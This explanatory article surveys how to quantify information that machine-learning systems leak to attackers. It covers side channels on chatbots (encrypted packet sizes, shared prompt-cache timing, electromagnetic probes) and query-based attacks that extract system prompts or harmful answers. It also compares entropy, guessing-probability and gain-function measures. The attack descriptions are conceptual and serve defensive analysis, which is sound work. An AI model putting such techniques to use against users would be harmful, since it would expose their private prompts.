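# Measuring the value of information that machine-learning systems leak to attackers

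## Side channels in deployed models and the question asked in 2010

A side channel is a way to learn a secret from how a computer system runs rather than from its intended output. An attacker might measure how long the system takes, how much data it sends, or how much memory or power it uses. Cryptographers encountered the problem first, because a chip that works with a secret key can take slightly more time or draw slightly more power depending on the key. One definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Side-Channel Attack*, still limits the term to leakage from "a physical cryptosystem". Machine-learning models in everyday use leak in the same ways. NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), therefore defines a side channel more broadly, as anything about a running program or its hardware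 (execution time, memory use, power consumption, electromagnetic emissions) from which an attacker can infer a secret.

Such leaks have proved fairly easy to find, but it is harder to say how much a given leak matters. Researchers have worked on that question since at least 2010 without settling on a standard answer.

### An eavesdropper in a café

Suppose someone in a café types a question into a chatbot. The connection uses TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, so another customer on the same Wi-Fi network cannot read the question or the answer. That customer can still see the size and arrival time of each encrypted packet.

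This reveals more than one might expect, because of how chatbots deliver text. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most services stream the tokens to the user as they appear, singly or in small batches, so that nobody has to stare at a blank screen. Encryption scrambles each chunk but barely changes its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, wrote the relation in one line:

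size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant. The packets therefore trace the lengths and the rhythm of the answer, and answers about one subject tend to have a different shape from answers about another. McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers on such traffic to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from thousands of unrelated ones, and for most of the 28 models they tried it worked well. Nobody had to break the encryption.

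An internet provider or a government agency can watch the same packets further upstream. Another side channel is open to other users of the same server. If the server keeps recent prompts in a shared cache, it answers faster when a new prompt resembles a stored one, so a user can time the answers and guess what somebody else asked. Models run at home can leak too. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recovered words from a model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, using a probe that picked up the processor's electromagnetic emissions.

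Some leaks resemble side channels but are not. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) examined 42 chatbot platforms and found nine whose web pages sent users' prompts, word for word, to outside tracking companies. The trackers receive the text itself, so they don't need to infer it. A leak through a model's ordinary answers also falls outside the strict definition, because the answers are the intended output.

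### What a deployed model has to hide

A secret, in this literature, is simply whatever the attacker wants to know. A deployed model holds several, and different people want them.

The most obvious secret for an attacker to seek is the user's prompt. According to Microsoft's plain-language account of its *Whisper Leak* research (2025), oppressive governments might look for conversations about protests, banned material, elections or journalism. The model's answer is nearly as sensitive, because it usually reveals the prompt. An insurer or an employer might pay for either.

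Training records interest a different set of attackers, who may want the contents of a record or only to know whether a certain person's record was in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues noted that knowing this alone can be a disclosure, because if the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, anyone whose record is in the data has the disease.

The model's owner also has secrets. The system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's input, may interest a competitor who wants to copy the product, or someone who wants to read its rules before trying to get round them. The architecture (how the network is built) and the weights (the numbers it learned in training) are worth stealing because they are expensive to produce. An attacker with a good copy of the model can also practise attacks on it in private, for as long as necessary.

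### Prior, posterior and channel

Attackers usually know something about the secret before they observe anything. The eavesdropper in the café already knows that most people ask chatbots about ordinary things and few ask about money laundering. The probabilities an attacker assigns to the possible values of the secret before the observation are called the prior, and the updated probabilities are called the posterior.

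The channel is a table with one row for each possible secret and one column for each possible observation. Each entry gives the probability of that observation if that secret is the true one, so every row adds up to 1. The term "channel" comes from communications engineering. IEEE's *Information leakage* describes the usual approach as treating a system like a noisy line from a secret input to a visible output. To get the posterior, the attacker multiplies the prior probability of each secret by its entry in the observed column, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

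A hypothetical example shows why the prior matters. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 concerns a forbidden topic, and a classifier flags 90% of those conversations and 1% of all others. Among a million conversations, 100 concern the topic, and the classifier flags 90 of them along with 9,999 of the others. A flag therefore raises the probability that a conversation concerns the topic from 0.01% to about 0.9%. That is a large relative increase, but an eavesdropper who trusted the flag would still be wrong more than 99 times in 100. If half of all conversations concerned the topic, a flag from the same channel and classifier, with the same error rates, would raise the probability from 50% to about 99%.

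The prior also includes whatever the attacker could have found out elsewhere. A company that hides its training data may gain less than it hopes, because an attacker with a similar dataset can often work out roughly what the model learned.

### The open problem of 2010

In *The security of machine learning* (*Machine Learning*, 2010), Barreno, Nelson and two colleagues at Berkeley classified the known attacks on learning systems and tried some of them on the spam filter SpamBayes. They left open the problem of measuring how much information a learning system leaks to an attacker, and in their closing discussion they called it one of the most promising directions for research.

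They saw two uses for such information. An attacker might extract personal data that the system has learned. For example, a spam filter learns from its users' mail, so the way it treats certain keywords can give clues about what those users write about and who writes to them. An attacker might also learn something about the system that makes the next attack more effective. The two uses need different measures, because a fact about the filter's internal settings may compromise nobody's privacy but still be what a spammer needs.

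Barreno and colleagues accepted that one can count leaked information in bits, but objected that bits can differ in how much they matter. A person's nine-digit social security number can do great damage in the wrong hands, while their nine-digit postal code is far more harmless. Yet each takes about 30 bits to write down if all nine digits are free to vary. So they asked whether anyone could develop a "theory of information for security" that would measure the value of what leaks.

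The 2010 paper ranks a social security number above a nine-digit postal code, which is right for the attacker most readers have in mind, an identity thief. A nine-digit American postal code can narrow an address down to one side of a street or a single building. That would be of little use to an identity thief but useful to a stalker, who might have no use for a social security number. This suggests that the value of a piece of information depends on what someone wants to do with it.

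It is also unclear whose value is meant. The victim suffers the harm in the example, but "value" suggests something the attacker gains. Earlier in the paper, Barreno and colleagues assumed for ease of exposition that every loss to the defender brings the attacker a similar benefit, though they added that their arguments did not depend on this. The assumption looks doubtful for leaks. A dissident might lose their freedom because the police learned the topic of one conversation, even if that information was worth little to the police.

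They named three possible sources for a theory. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory starts from probabilities and treats information as a reduction in uncertainty. Andrey Kolmogorov's approach needs no probabilities. It defines the information in a string as the length of the shortest program that prints it, a quantity that no general procedure can compute. Andrew Yao asked what a party with limited computing power can get out of a message. Yao's question is important for security because an email encrypted with a public-key cipher contains everything an eavesdropper with unlimited time needs to recover the text. A calculation that ignores computing effort would therefore count the whole text as leaked, even though the encrypted email is close to noise for anyone with a real computer.

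All three approaches measure how much information there is or how much of it someone can extract. None accounts for how useful the information is, which is what distinguishes the social security number from the postal code.

The 2010 paper was about the internal state of learning systems and mentioned side channels only as a wider application, saying that the theory could help in "quantifying the risk associated with various side channel attacks". That application remains relevant. The social security number example has also become less hypothetical. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that extracted full social security numbers from AI agents through their harmless-looking answers, so a model can leak a secret even if it correctly refuses to state it.

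### Nelson's version of the question

Blaine Nelson, the second author of the 2010 paper, approached the problem differently in a doctoral thesis that November, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010). Nelson studied attackers trying to get something past a classifier. A spammer, for example, has an ideal message, and every change to it loses some sales. The spammer can send test messages to see which ones the filter blocks, and aims to find a message that gets through with the smallest loss of sales.

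Theorists had mostly asked how many such queries an attacker needs to come close to the lowest-cost message. Nelson doubted that this describes real attackers, who have a limited number of tries and will settle for a message that is good enough. In question 6.12 of the thesis, Nelson therefore asked how far an attacker's cost falls after a given number of queries, in the worst case or on average. Nelson also asked about "the expected value of each query to the adversary" and how an attacker should best use a fixed number of queries.

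Here the value of a query is the amount by which it reduces the attacker's cost. Suppose a spammer's best message so far needs 12 altered words, and the next query finds one that needs only 9. That query was worth three words. But if the spammer would have been content with 10, any improvement below 10 is worthless to them, so the query was worth two. Further queries would then be worth nothing, however much they revealed about the filter. Nelson modeled this with a cost function that is flat below a threshold.

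How much an attacker learns depends on the form of the reply as well as the number of queries. If a filter scores inputs with a weighted sum of D features and returns the score instead of only "blocked" or "passed", an attacker can reconstruct the whole rule from D + 1 queries by solving linear equations.

Question 6.12 was about evading classifiers, where the attacker chooses each query. An eavesdropper often can't choose which traffic to observe, but the value of an observation is still how much it improves what the attacker can do next.

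### What a usable measure would have to do

In *Black-box Security*, Cherubin (2018) called how much a system leaks about a secret "one of the most fundamental questions in security and privacy". People who find leaks still report them in whatever unit suits the attack. McDonald and Bar Or gave a score for how well a classifier separates one topic from the rest. Alhalawani and colleagues gave the share of 50 sensitive keywords that their attack identified (97.2%). For words new to the attack, they gave the median position of the right word in a ranking of the model's vocabulary (54th out of about 128,000). Readers cannot tell from these figures which leak is worse.

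A measure that did better would have to satisfy at least five requirements.

A measure of the value of leaked information would have to reflect what the attacker wants. *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity* borrows a principle from game theory, that the value of information is the amount by which it raises a player's expected payoff. The paper accordingly treats a leak as significant when the leak helps the attacker construct a damaging strategy.

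The measure would also have to be computable for a real system. In the café example, the channel is a table with a row for every prompt a person might type and a column for every possible sequence of packet sizes and delays, which is far too large to write out. McDonald and Bar Or worked from samples of at most 21,716 queries per model, and any practical measure will have to be estimated in a similar way.

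A measurement of leakage should still hold when attacks improve. McDonald and Bar Or found that their classifiers got better with more training data, so Microsoft described the published results as a baseline. A score that rises whenever somebody trains a better classifier partly measures the quality of the classifier.

Leaks seldom occur alone, so a measure should account for combinations. For one small OpenAI model hosted by Microsoft, a classifier that used only packet timing scored 84.0% and one that used only packet sizes scored 91.0%, on a scale where 100% is perfect. An eavesdropper sees both timing and sizes, and the two scores do not determine how well a classifier using both would score. Similarly, scores for single conversations do not determine how much ten conversations by one user reveal together.

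A measure of leakage should also help providers decide how to respond. They can pad their packets with random text, send tokens in larger batches or inject dummy packets, but each of these uses more bandwidth or slows the service. OpenAI chose to add random text of varying length to streamed responses. Microsoft did the same on its Azure cloud service and judged that the remaining leak was "no longer a practical risk". That may well be right, but a provider with tighter margins or more vulnerable users would have no obvious way to redo that judgement for its own service. Vassilev and colleagues adopt a definition of risk with two parts, the extent to which an event threatens a system and the severity of the outcome. A measure of leakage could supply some, but not all, of the information needed to assess risk in this sense.

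These requirements conflict. The more closely a measure fits one attacker's aims, the less a defender can learn from it about other attackers. But a guarantee against every attacker usually requires more knowledge of the channel than anyone can get from samples.

### Four small leaks

Real channels are too large to work through by hand, so it helps to have a toy case on which to try out each measure. A user sends a chatbot one request. It concerns either health or cooking, and it is in either English or French. All four combinations are equally likely, so the attacker's prior gives each of them a probability of 1/4. Four different leaks are possible:

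| Request | Topic leak shows | Language leak shows | Noisy topic leak shows | Parity leak shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| health/English | health | English | health (3/4) or cooking (1/4) | pair A |
| health/French | health | French | health (3/4) or cooking (1/4) | pair B |
| cooking/English | cooking | English | cooking (3/4) or health (1/4) | pair B |
| cooking/French | cooking | French | cooking (3/4) or health (1/4) | pair A |

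The topic leak is an idealised version of the eavesdropper in the café. It always reveals the correct topic but never the language. If it reveals "health", the posterior is 1/2 for health/English, 1/2 for health/French and zero for the others.

The language leak does the reverse. It also has a real counterpart. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that the number of tokens in a translation varies with the target language, so the total response time is a clue to which language the user wanted.

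The noisy topic leak is closer to what classifiers achieve in practice. It reports the topic correctly three times in four, whatever the language. After a report of "health", each of the two health requests has a posterior probability of 3/8 and each of the two cooking requests has 1/8.

The parity leak is more contrived. It could arise if a service sent health/English and cooking/French requests to one machine and the other two kinds to another, and the attacker could see which machine was busy. Seeing the first machine busy (pair A) leaves health/English and cooking/French with probability 1/2 each. This rules out two of the four requests, but an attacker who cares only about the topic still has even odds between health and cooking.

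## The view that leakage should be counted in bits

Claude Shannon's theory of information, one of the three starting points that Barreno and colleagues suggested, can already score the four leaks. It measures an attacker's uncertainty about a secret X by its entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability the attacker gives to each possible value x. Four equally likely requests have an entropy of 2 bits, and an attacker would need two yes/no questions to identify the right one (is it about health, and is it in English?). Mutual information is the average fall in entropy once the attacker has seen an observation Y:

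I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the entropy of the posterior, averaged over the possible observations. *Privacy engineering through obfuscation* (2023) describes mutual information as the average number of yes/no questions the attacker no longer has to ask.

The topic, language and parity leaks each leave two equally likely requests, which reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1, so each leaks 1 bit. The noisy topic leak leaves posterior probabilities of 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, which have an entropy of about 1.81 bits. It therefore leaks only about 0.19 bit, even though it gives the right topic three times in four.

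### The case for bits

Providers seldom know who is watching their traffic or why, but they can calculate mutual information with only a prior and a channel. They can also use bits to measure leakage through packet sizes, cache timings and power readings. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) cites an example from Tor, a network that hides which websites its users visit. Picking out one of 100 equally likely websites takes 6.64 bits. Li and colleagues found in 2018 that no single feature of Tor's traffic leaked more than 3.45 bits, but that the features together leaked about 6.6 bits, almost enough to identify the website.

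Another advantage of mutual information over attack scores is that its true value stays the same when somebody trains a better classifier, although estimates of it may change. This is because no analysis of the traffic can extract more information about the secret than the traffic contains (the "data processing inequality").

Bits are also convenient to calculate with, because the bits from two observations can be added together if the analyst counts only what the second adds to the first. Malacaria (2011), in *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow*, compared Shannon's measure with two measures based on guessing and found that only Shannon's is symmetric, meaning that an observation reveals as much about the secret as the secret does about the observation. An analyst can therefore calculate the leak from a program without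 randomness using only the entropy of its outputs.

### Bits and the cost of an attack

If each observation leaks at most I bits, then n observations leak at most n × I bits, so mutual information limits how fast any attacker can learn. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, used this idea to estimate how many queries an attack on a language model needs:

N_min = log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

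T is what the attacker wants to know, Z is what the attacker sees after one query, and ε is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept. If each query leaks 0.1 bit and the attacker accepts a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 66 queries. Doubling the leak per query halves that number, while reducing the accepted chance of failure a hundredfold, to 0.01%, only doubles it.

Kaneko and Baldwin present the formula as a strict minimum, which is wrong for yes/no secrets. If a reply reveals such a secret without any noise, then one query is enough, but the formula still asks for 6.6 queries at a 1% chance of failure. Their version for a secret with K equally likely values is safer:

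N_min ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I(Z;T)

For example, an attacker who wants a 1,000-bit secret, accepts a 10% chance of failure and learns half a bit per query needs at least about 1,800 queries. The simpler formula works better as a rule for how the number of queries an attack needs changes with the size of the leak.

The formula did well as such a rule in experiments. Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks tried to recover a hidden system prompt, obtain harmful answers, or restore text that the researchers had made the model forget. The attacker always saw the model's answer, and in some runs also saw its written reasoning, its token scores (the numbers from which it chooses each token), or both. These are visible outputs, not side channels in the strict sense, but the formula applies to any observation.

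Nobody can calculate mutual information directly for replies this complex, so Kaneko and Baldwin trained a neural network to estimate it. They used three estimators, each of which gives a lower bound on the true leak, and kept the highest result. If the estimate is still too low, the calculated number of queries an attacker needs will be too high, and a provider who bases a query limit on that number will have a smaller safety margin than expected.

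The number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the size of the leak, as long as the attacker used each reply to choose the next query. The formula predicts a slope of −1 on a logarithmic plot, and the average slopes for the seven models were between −1.03 and −0.97. Attackers who saw only answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw token scores needed about a hundred, and those who saw the full reasoning needed a few dozen. Making the model's output less random reduced the leak and correspondingly raised the number of queries.

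Other attackers reworded a fixed set of prompts and ignored the replies, so they made no use of the leaked bits. Their slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, which means a bigger leak helped them little or not at all.

This is good evidence that bits can predict something attackers care about. But in these experiments T was a flag for whether the attack had succeeded, so Kaneko and Baldwin had already put the attacker's aim into the calculation. Choosing the secret to match the attacker's aim would also change the scores of the four small leaks. If the secret is the topic alone rather than the whole request, the topic leak is still worth 1 bit, but the language and parity leaks are worth 0 bits. Somebody has to decide what counts as the secret, which is hard to do without some view of what attackers want.

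### Why encrypted traffic leaks

Since a leak of zero bits means that the observation and the secret are independent, mutual information also gives a precise meaning to "no leak". Liu, Cheng and Liu proved in February 2026 that encrypted traffic cannot reach zero under certain conditions. Consider two activities, such as visits to website A and website B. The proof makes five assumptions:

- Before encryption, the traffic of the two activities differs on average by at least Δ in some statistic, such as the total number of bytes.
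- Encryption and the network distort the traffic by no more than C on average.
- A distortion of a given size changes the statistic by at most L times that size.
- The eavesdropper's equipment preserves at least a fraction ρ of any difference that reaches it.
- The distortion is too small to wipe out the original difference, meaning that C is less than Δ/2L.

If the two activities are equally likely, it follows that

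I(X;Y) ≥ (1 / (2 ln 2)) × (ρ(Δ − 2LC) / 2)²

The proof tracks how much of the difference between the two activities' averages reaches the eavesdropper. The difference starts at Δ or more, distortion can shift each average by up to LC, and the eavesdropper keeps at least a fraction ρ of what remains. In a numerical example from Liu and colleagues, Δ is 1, LC is 0.2 and ρ is 0.8. The formula then guarantees a leak of only 0.04 bit or more, but with the same values some classifier can tell the two activities apart at least 62% of the time. Conversely, if the leak is 0.1 bit, no classifier can be right more than about 68% of the time.

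Small leaks also accumulate if the eavesdropper can watch the same activity repeatedly. Liu and colleagues multiply the leak by the number of observations, but the product is only an upper limit. If the noisy topic leak reports on the same topic twice, it reveals 0.33 bit in total, not 0.38, and no number of reports can reveal more than the 1 bit that the topic contains.

The title's claim of inevitability depends heavily on the fifth assumption, which a provider can break by adding enough padding or delay. The theorem then no longer applies. Liu and colleagues argue that the overhead is too high in practice. Padding every packet to 1,500 bytes would make a 40-byte acknowledgement almost 40 times as large, and Tamaraw, a strong defence for Tor, increased delays by 78% and bandwidth by 135%. The argument is convincing for video and web pages, whose traffic differs enormously. It is less clearly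 right for two chatbot answers of similar length, because Δ may be small enough for modest padding to cover it.

### Assigning bits to code

Programmers who want to reduce a leak need to know where it comes from. *CACHEQL* (Yuan, Liu and Wang, 2022) used mutual information to locate the sources of leaks through cache side channels, in which an attacker on the same machine sees which parts of memory another program uses.

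In one of their examples, a secret is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The program uses one memory location if the secret is 0 and a different location otherwise. A spy who sees the location for 0 learns the whole secret, or 2 bits. A spy who sees the other location rules out only one of the four values and learns log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. The average leak, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is about 0.81 bits.

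Real programs can produce millions of memory records in one run. CacheQL trains a neural network to distinguish true pairs of secrets and memory records from shuffled pairs, and converts the network's confidence into bits. It then divides the bits among the records using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain. Each record's share is the average amount it adds to the total across all possible orders of adding the records.

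Yuan and colleagues tested this on a version of the AES cipher in the OpenSSL cryptographic library. CacheQL measured a leak of all 128 bits of the key, divided evenly among 16 table lookups. An earlier tool, Abacus, had reported 413.6 leaked bits from a 128-bit key because it scored each place in the code separately and counted the same information several times. CacheQL also correctly reported zero leakage for 13 routines designed to behave identically for every key.

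The results for RSA, another cipher, were more useful to programmers. Modern libraries mask RSA calculations with random numbers. With masking on, most of the remaining leakage came from the code that loads and converts the key before decryption, which earlier tools had mostly not analyzed. Yuan and colleagues tested cryptographic and image software, not language models, but the owner of a model server would also have to decide which code to fix first.

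Bits are much less informative when they come from a rough model of the attacks. Duddu and Rao (2019), in *AIRAVATA*, made an early attempt to measure how much attacks reveal about a neural network. They considered five kinds of attack, three of which used side channels, and six attributes that an attacker might learn, including the number of layers and the weights. They used published work to compile a yes/no table of which attributes each combination of attacks would reveal. They labelled the attacker's knowledge "high" for all six attributes, "medium" for three to five and "low" for fewer, then trained a Bayesian network (a model of how uncertain events depend on one another) on the table.

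By this method, learning one attribute was worth between 0.227 and 0.556 bit. The settings of the training objective ranked highest and the weights lowest, although most attackers would surely prefer the weights. The figures depend on the table and on thresholds that Duddu and Rao called subjective. They describe how well each attribute predicts the label, and nobody measured a leak from a running model to obtain them.

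### Two programs with nearly the same score

By 2009 mutual information was becoming the standard measure of leakage from programs. Geoffrey Smith argued against it that year in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*. Aarhus University's lecture slides *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduce key pages of the paper. Smith compared two programs that handle a random secret. The comparison works for secrets of many lengths, and the example here uses a 128-bit key.

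The "lottery program" checks whether the key ends in three zeros. If it does, which happens one time in eight, the program prints the whole key. Otherwise it prints the number 1. The "suffix program" always prints only the last 17 bits of the key.

The lottery program reveals all 128 bits of the key one time in eight, which contributes 16 bits to the average. The rest of the time it only rules out the keys that end in three zeros, which contributes another 0.17 bit. Its mutual information is therefore 16.17 bits, compared with 17 bits for the suffix program, so by this measure the suffix program leaks slightly more. But an attacker who watches the lottery program learns the entire key one time in eight. An attacker who watches the suffix program must still guess 111 bits, with a chance of about 1 in 2.6 × 10³³ of being right.

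Shannon's measure does provide a different kind of guarantee, about the average number of guesses an attacker needs. *Asymptotic information leakage under one-try attacks* cites a 1994 result by Massey that relates entropy to this average. For the lottery program the average is extremely high, because seven times in eight the attacker has learned almost nothing, but it does not protect the remaining one in eight keys. Lecture slides from the University of California, Santa Barbara give a more extreme example, in which an attacker can correctly guess a secret with 500.5 bits of entropy half the time. One value has a probability of 1/2, and an enormous number of others share the rest.

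A shared prompt cache can resemble the lottery program. Most of an attacker's test prompts match nothing and reveal very little, but a fast reply can reveal most of what another user typed.

Malacaria replied to Smith that the comparison depends on a prior in which all keys are equally likely. The ranking can change with the prior. If every key ended in three zeros and the attacker knew it, the lottery program would reveal all 125 unknown bits and the suffix program only 14, so mutual information would rank them correctly. However, well-designed software chooses keys uniformly at random, so Smith's prior is the normal one for keys. An attacker also faces only one prior at a time.

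A better defence is that averages suit some attackers. According to *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019), mutual information is appropriate for a channel that someone uses many times, but not for an attacker who receives only one or a few outputs. Kaneko and Baldwin's attackers sent dozens or hundreds of queries, and the number they needed depended closely on the number of bits leaked, but the eavesdropper in the café may see only one conversation.

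### Measuring the best single guess

Smith's repair was to measure directly what the attacker can do with one guess. Before the observation, the best guess is the most likely secret, so the guessing probability is simply the largest probability in the prior. After it, the attacker picks the most likely secret for whichever observation occurred. In the notation of *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems* (2015), with C for the channel and π for the prior, the two guessing probabilities are

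V(π) = maxₓ π[x]

V(π, C) = Σ_y maxₓ π[x] C[x,y]

The leakage in bits is log₂ of the ratio of the attacker's chance of guessing correctly after the observation to the chance before it, so one bit means the observation doubles that chance. Smith admitted that allowing only one guess might seem unreasonable, but noted that m guesses are at most m times as likely to succeed as one. So if a practical number of guesses poses a serious threat, a single guess already has a noticeable chance of success.

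This measure separates the two programs clearly. The lottery program now leaks about 125 bits and the suffix program still leaks 17. For the four small leaks it gives the following results:

| Leak | Mutual information | Chance of guessing the request, before and after | Leakage by guessing probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic leak | 1 bit | 25%, 50% | 1 bit |
| Language leak | 1 bit | 25%, 50% | 1 bit |
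| Noisy topic leak | 0.19 bit | 25%, 37.5% | 0.58 bit |
| Parity leak | 1 bit | 25%, 50% | 1 bit |

The noisy topic leak rises from 0.19 bit to 0.58 bit, but the topic and language leaks remain tied. Smith proved that when all secrets are equally likely and a program has no randomness, its leakage is log₂ of the number of different outputs it can produce. The topic and language leaks each have two possible outputs, so they get the same score regardless of what those outputs reveal. Alvim and colleagues later extended Smith's measure with gain functions, which allow for differences in what attackers want.

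Smith also found a tie that is harder to judge, between the lottery program and one that always prints all but the last three bits of the key. Measured by guessing probability, the two leak almost exactly the same amount. An attacker with eight guesses would prefer the second program, because eight guesses are enough to find the key. If a wrong guess would set off an alarm, the lottery program might be more dangerous, because its attacker knows when the printed key is real and can avoid guessing otherwise. Smith took such cases as a sign of how difficult it is to cover many threats with "a single number", but still thought that the chance of success in one guess was a useful basis for a measure.

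For surveillance, however, the best single guess can be a very poor basis for measuring leakage. *Privacy engineering through obfuscation* notes that the measure essentially disregards what leaks about less likely secrets. In the earlier example of a classifier that looks for a rare forbidden topic, the best guess about any one conversation is that it is innocent, even after a flag. The probability of guessing correctly therefore does not change, so the leakage by this measure is exactly zero. The mutual information is about 0.0006 bit. Yet if a government could investigate every flag, it would catch 90% of the people who discussed the topic by looking at about 1% of all conversations.

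## The view that leakage is worth what the attacker can gain from it

The government in that example needs to decide which users to investigate, not name the topic of every conversation, and the flags improve that decision. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, has a standard way to value such an improvement, which the engineer Ronald Howard set out in 1966. A piece of information is worth the best expected payoff someone can get with it minus the best they can get without it.

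By this rule, information that would not change anybody's actions is worth nothing, however many bits it contains. Information also can't have a negative value on average for someone who understands it, because they could always ignore it. This approach answers Barreno and colleagues more directly than the others do, because it can give a social security number and a postal code different values.

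### Gain functions

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, built a measure of leakage on the same principle. They start with a list of actions the attacker could take. A gain function g(w, x) is a table that gives the payoff of each action w for each possible secret x. With π for the prior and C for the channel, the attacker's best expected gain before and after the observation is

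V_g(π) = max_w Σₓ π[x] g(w,x)

V_g(π, C) = Σ_y max_w Σₓ π[x] C[x,y] g(w,x)

In the second formula, the attacker picks the best action for each observation y, and the sum weights each result by how often y occurs. The two formulas define prior and posterior g-vulnerability, respectively. Additive g-leakage is the posterior value minus the prior value, and multiplicative g-leakage is the posterior value divided by the prior value. The 2012 paper used the logarithm of this ratio, but later work mostly dropped the logarithm.

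Smith's guessing probability is the special case in which the actions are guesses at the whole secret, and the attacker gains 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. Other tables can reward an attacker for guessing part of the secret, coming close, or being right within three tries.

### A blackmailer

Suppose a blackmailer gains 100 by accusing a user who asked the chatbot about health, loses 100 by accusing anyone else, and gets 0 for doing nothing. Half of all requests concern health, so accusing a user at random has an expected gain of 0. The blackmailer's prior value is therefore 0.

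With the topic leak, the blackmailer accuses exactly the half of users who asked about health and gains 100 from each, so the leak is worth 50 per user. The language leak is worth 0, because health and cooking are still equally likely after the blackmailer learns the language. The parity leak is worth 0 for the same reason.

The noisy topic leak reports "health" for half of all users. If the blackmailer accuses one of these users, he gains 100 three times in four and loses 100 one time in four, an average gain of 50. After a report of "cooking" he does nothing. The leak is therefore worth 25 per user, half as much as the topic leak, though it carries only about a fifth as many bits (0.19 compared with 1). The language and parity leaks each carry a full bit but are useless to this attacker.

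These figures measure the blackmailer's gains, which can be a poor guide to the harm. Suppose an accusation does 1,000 of harm to the accused person, whether or not it is true. The blackmailer accuses half of all users under both the topic leak and the noisy topic leak, so each leak does 500 of harm per user on average, although the topic leak is worth twice as much to the blackmailer. A quarter of the people accused because of the noisy leak asked only about cooking. A provider who wanted to measure harm would need a second table showing how much each of the attacker's actions harms the victim.

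### Differences and ratios

The blackmailer's multiplicative leakage would be 50 divided by 0, which is undefined. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) develops additive leakage partly to deal with economic gains and losses. It shows that additive leakage stays the same when a constant is added to every entry in the gain table, and multiplicative leakage does when every entry is multiplied by a positive constant.

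If the blackmailer also had an unrelated income of $100 per user, the topic leak would raise the total from $100 to $150, a ratio of 1.5. With an unrelated income of $1,000, the ratio would be only 1.05. The difference is $50 in both cases. However, counting in cents instead of dollars would multiply the difference by 100 and leave the ratio unchanged.

If the gains are in money, additive leakage is the attacker's expected income from the leak, which the attacker can compare with the cost of the attack. If watching each user cost 30, the attacker would profit from the topic leak but not from the noisy topic leak.

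The ratio and the difference can each mislead on their own. A leak that raises an attacker's chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ has an enormous ratio, but the attack remains hopeless. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 turns a secure system into an insecure one, yet the difference is the same as for a rise from 0.4 to 0.7. Alvim and colleagues tentatively suggested calling a leak significant only if both the ratio and the difference are large. That seems sensible when both exist, but the ratio is undefined for an attacker with a prior value of 0.

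### Flagging a topic, finding a password, copying a model

The government's gain function has two actions, investigate and ignore. Suppose an investigation costs 1 unit and each person found is worth F units. Investigating someone who discussed the forbidden topic then gains F − 1 units, investigating anyone else loses 1, and ignoring a conversation gains 0. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the classifier flagged 10,089, of which 90 were about the topic. If F is 1,000, following the flags gains 90,000 units and costs 10,089, a profit of about 80,000. Without the flags, the government would do best to investigate nobody. The leak is therefore worth about 0.08 units per conversation, whereas its value was zero when measured by the best single guess.

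If F is below about 112, the leak is worth nothing because the flags are not worth following. It is also worth nothing if F is above about 99,000, because the government would then investigate everybody, flagged or not. The leak matters most to a government between these extremes, which cares enough to act but has to choose its targets.

The value of a leak depends on what the attacker wants. Alvim and colleagues considered a database with 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password, and a program that reveals the password of one randomly chosen user. For an attacker who wants the entire database, this raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰. An attacker who only wants to log in as any user guesses a user and a password, and gains 1 if they match. This attacker's chance rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Both chances grow by a factor of 1,024, but the increase is negligible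 for the first attacker and about 0.999 for the second. An analyst could make the gains more realistic by subtracting something for a wrong password that locks the account, or by assigning a higher gain to administrators' accounts.

A competitor who wants to copy a model's behavior doesn't need the exact weights. Each action is a candidate copy, and its gain might be the share of inputs on which it matches the original's answer. Suppose the competitor can build a copy that agrees with the original on 80% of inputs, and one that agrees on 88% after learning the architecture through a side channel. The leak is worth 8 percentage points of agreement. The probability of guessing all the weights correctly would not reflect this gain, because it is close to zero with or without the leak.

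In this case, the leak's value depends heavily on the shape of the gain function. The same leak is worth nothing if customers would pay only for a copy that agrees with the original on at least 95% of inputs, but it is worth the product's entire value if they would accept 85%. Nelson's spammer, who stops caring once a message is good enough, had the same kind of threshold.

### Which attacker cares about bits?

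Mutual information is also a form of additive g-leakage, as Alvim and colleagues showed in 2014. In this case, the attacker assigns a probability to every possible secret and receives the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. This payoff is never positive, and it is highest on average when the attacker reports their honest beliefs. The best expected payoff is then minus the entropy, so the expected gain from an observation is exactly the mutual information. Few criminals have a payoff like this, which helps explain why ranking the four leaks in bits gives such a different order from ranking them by their value to the blackmailer.

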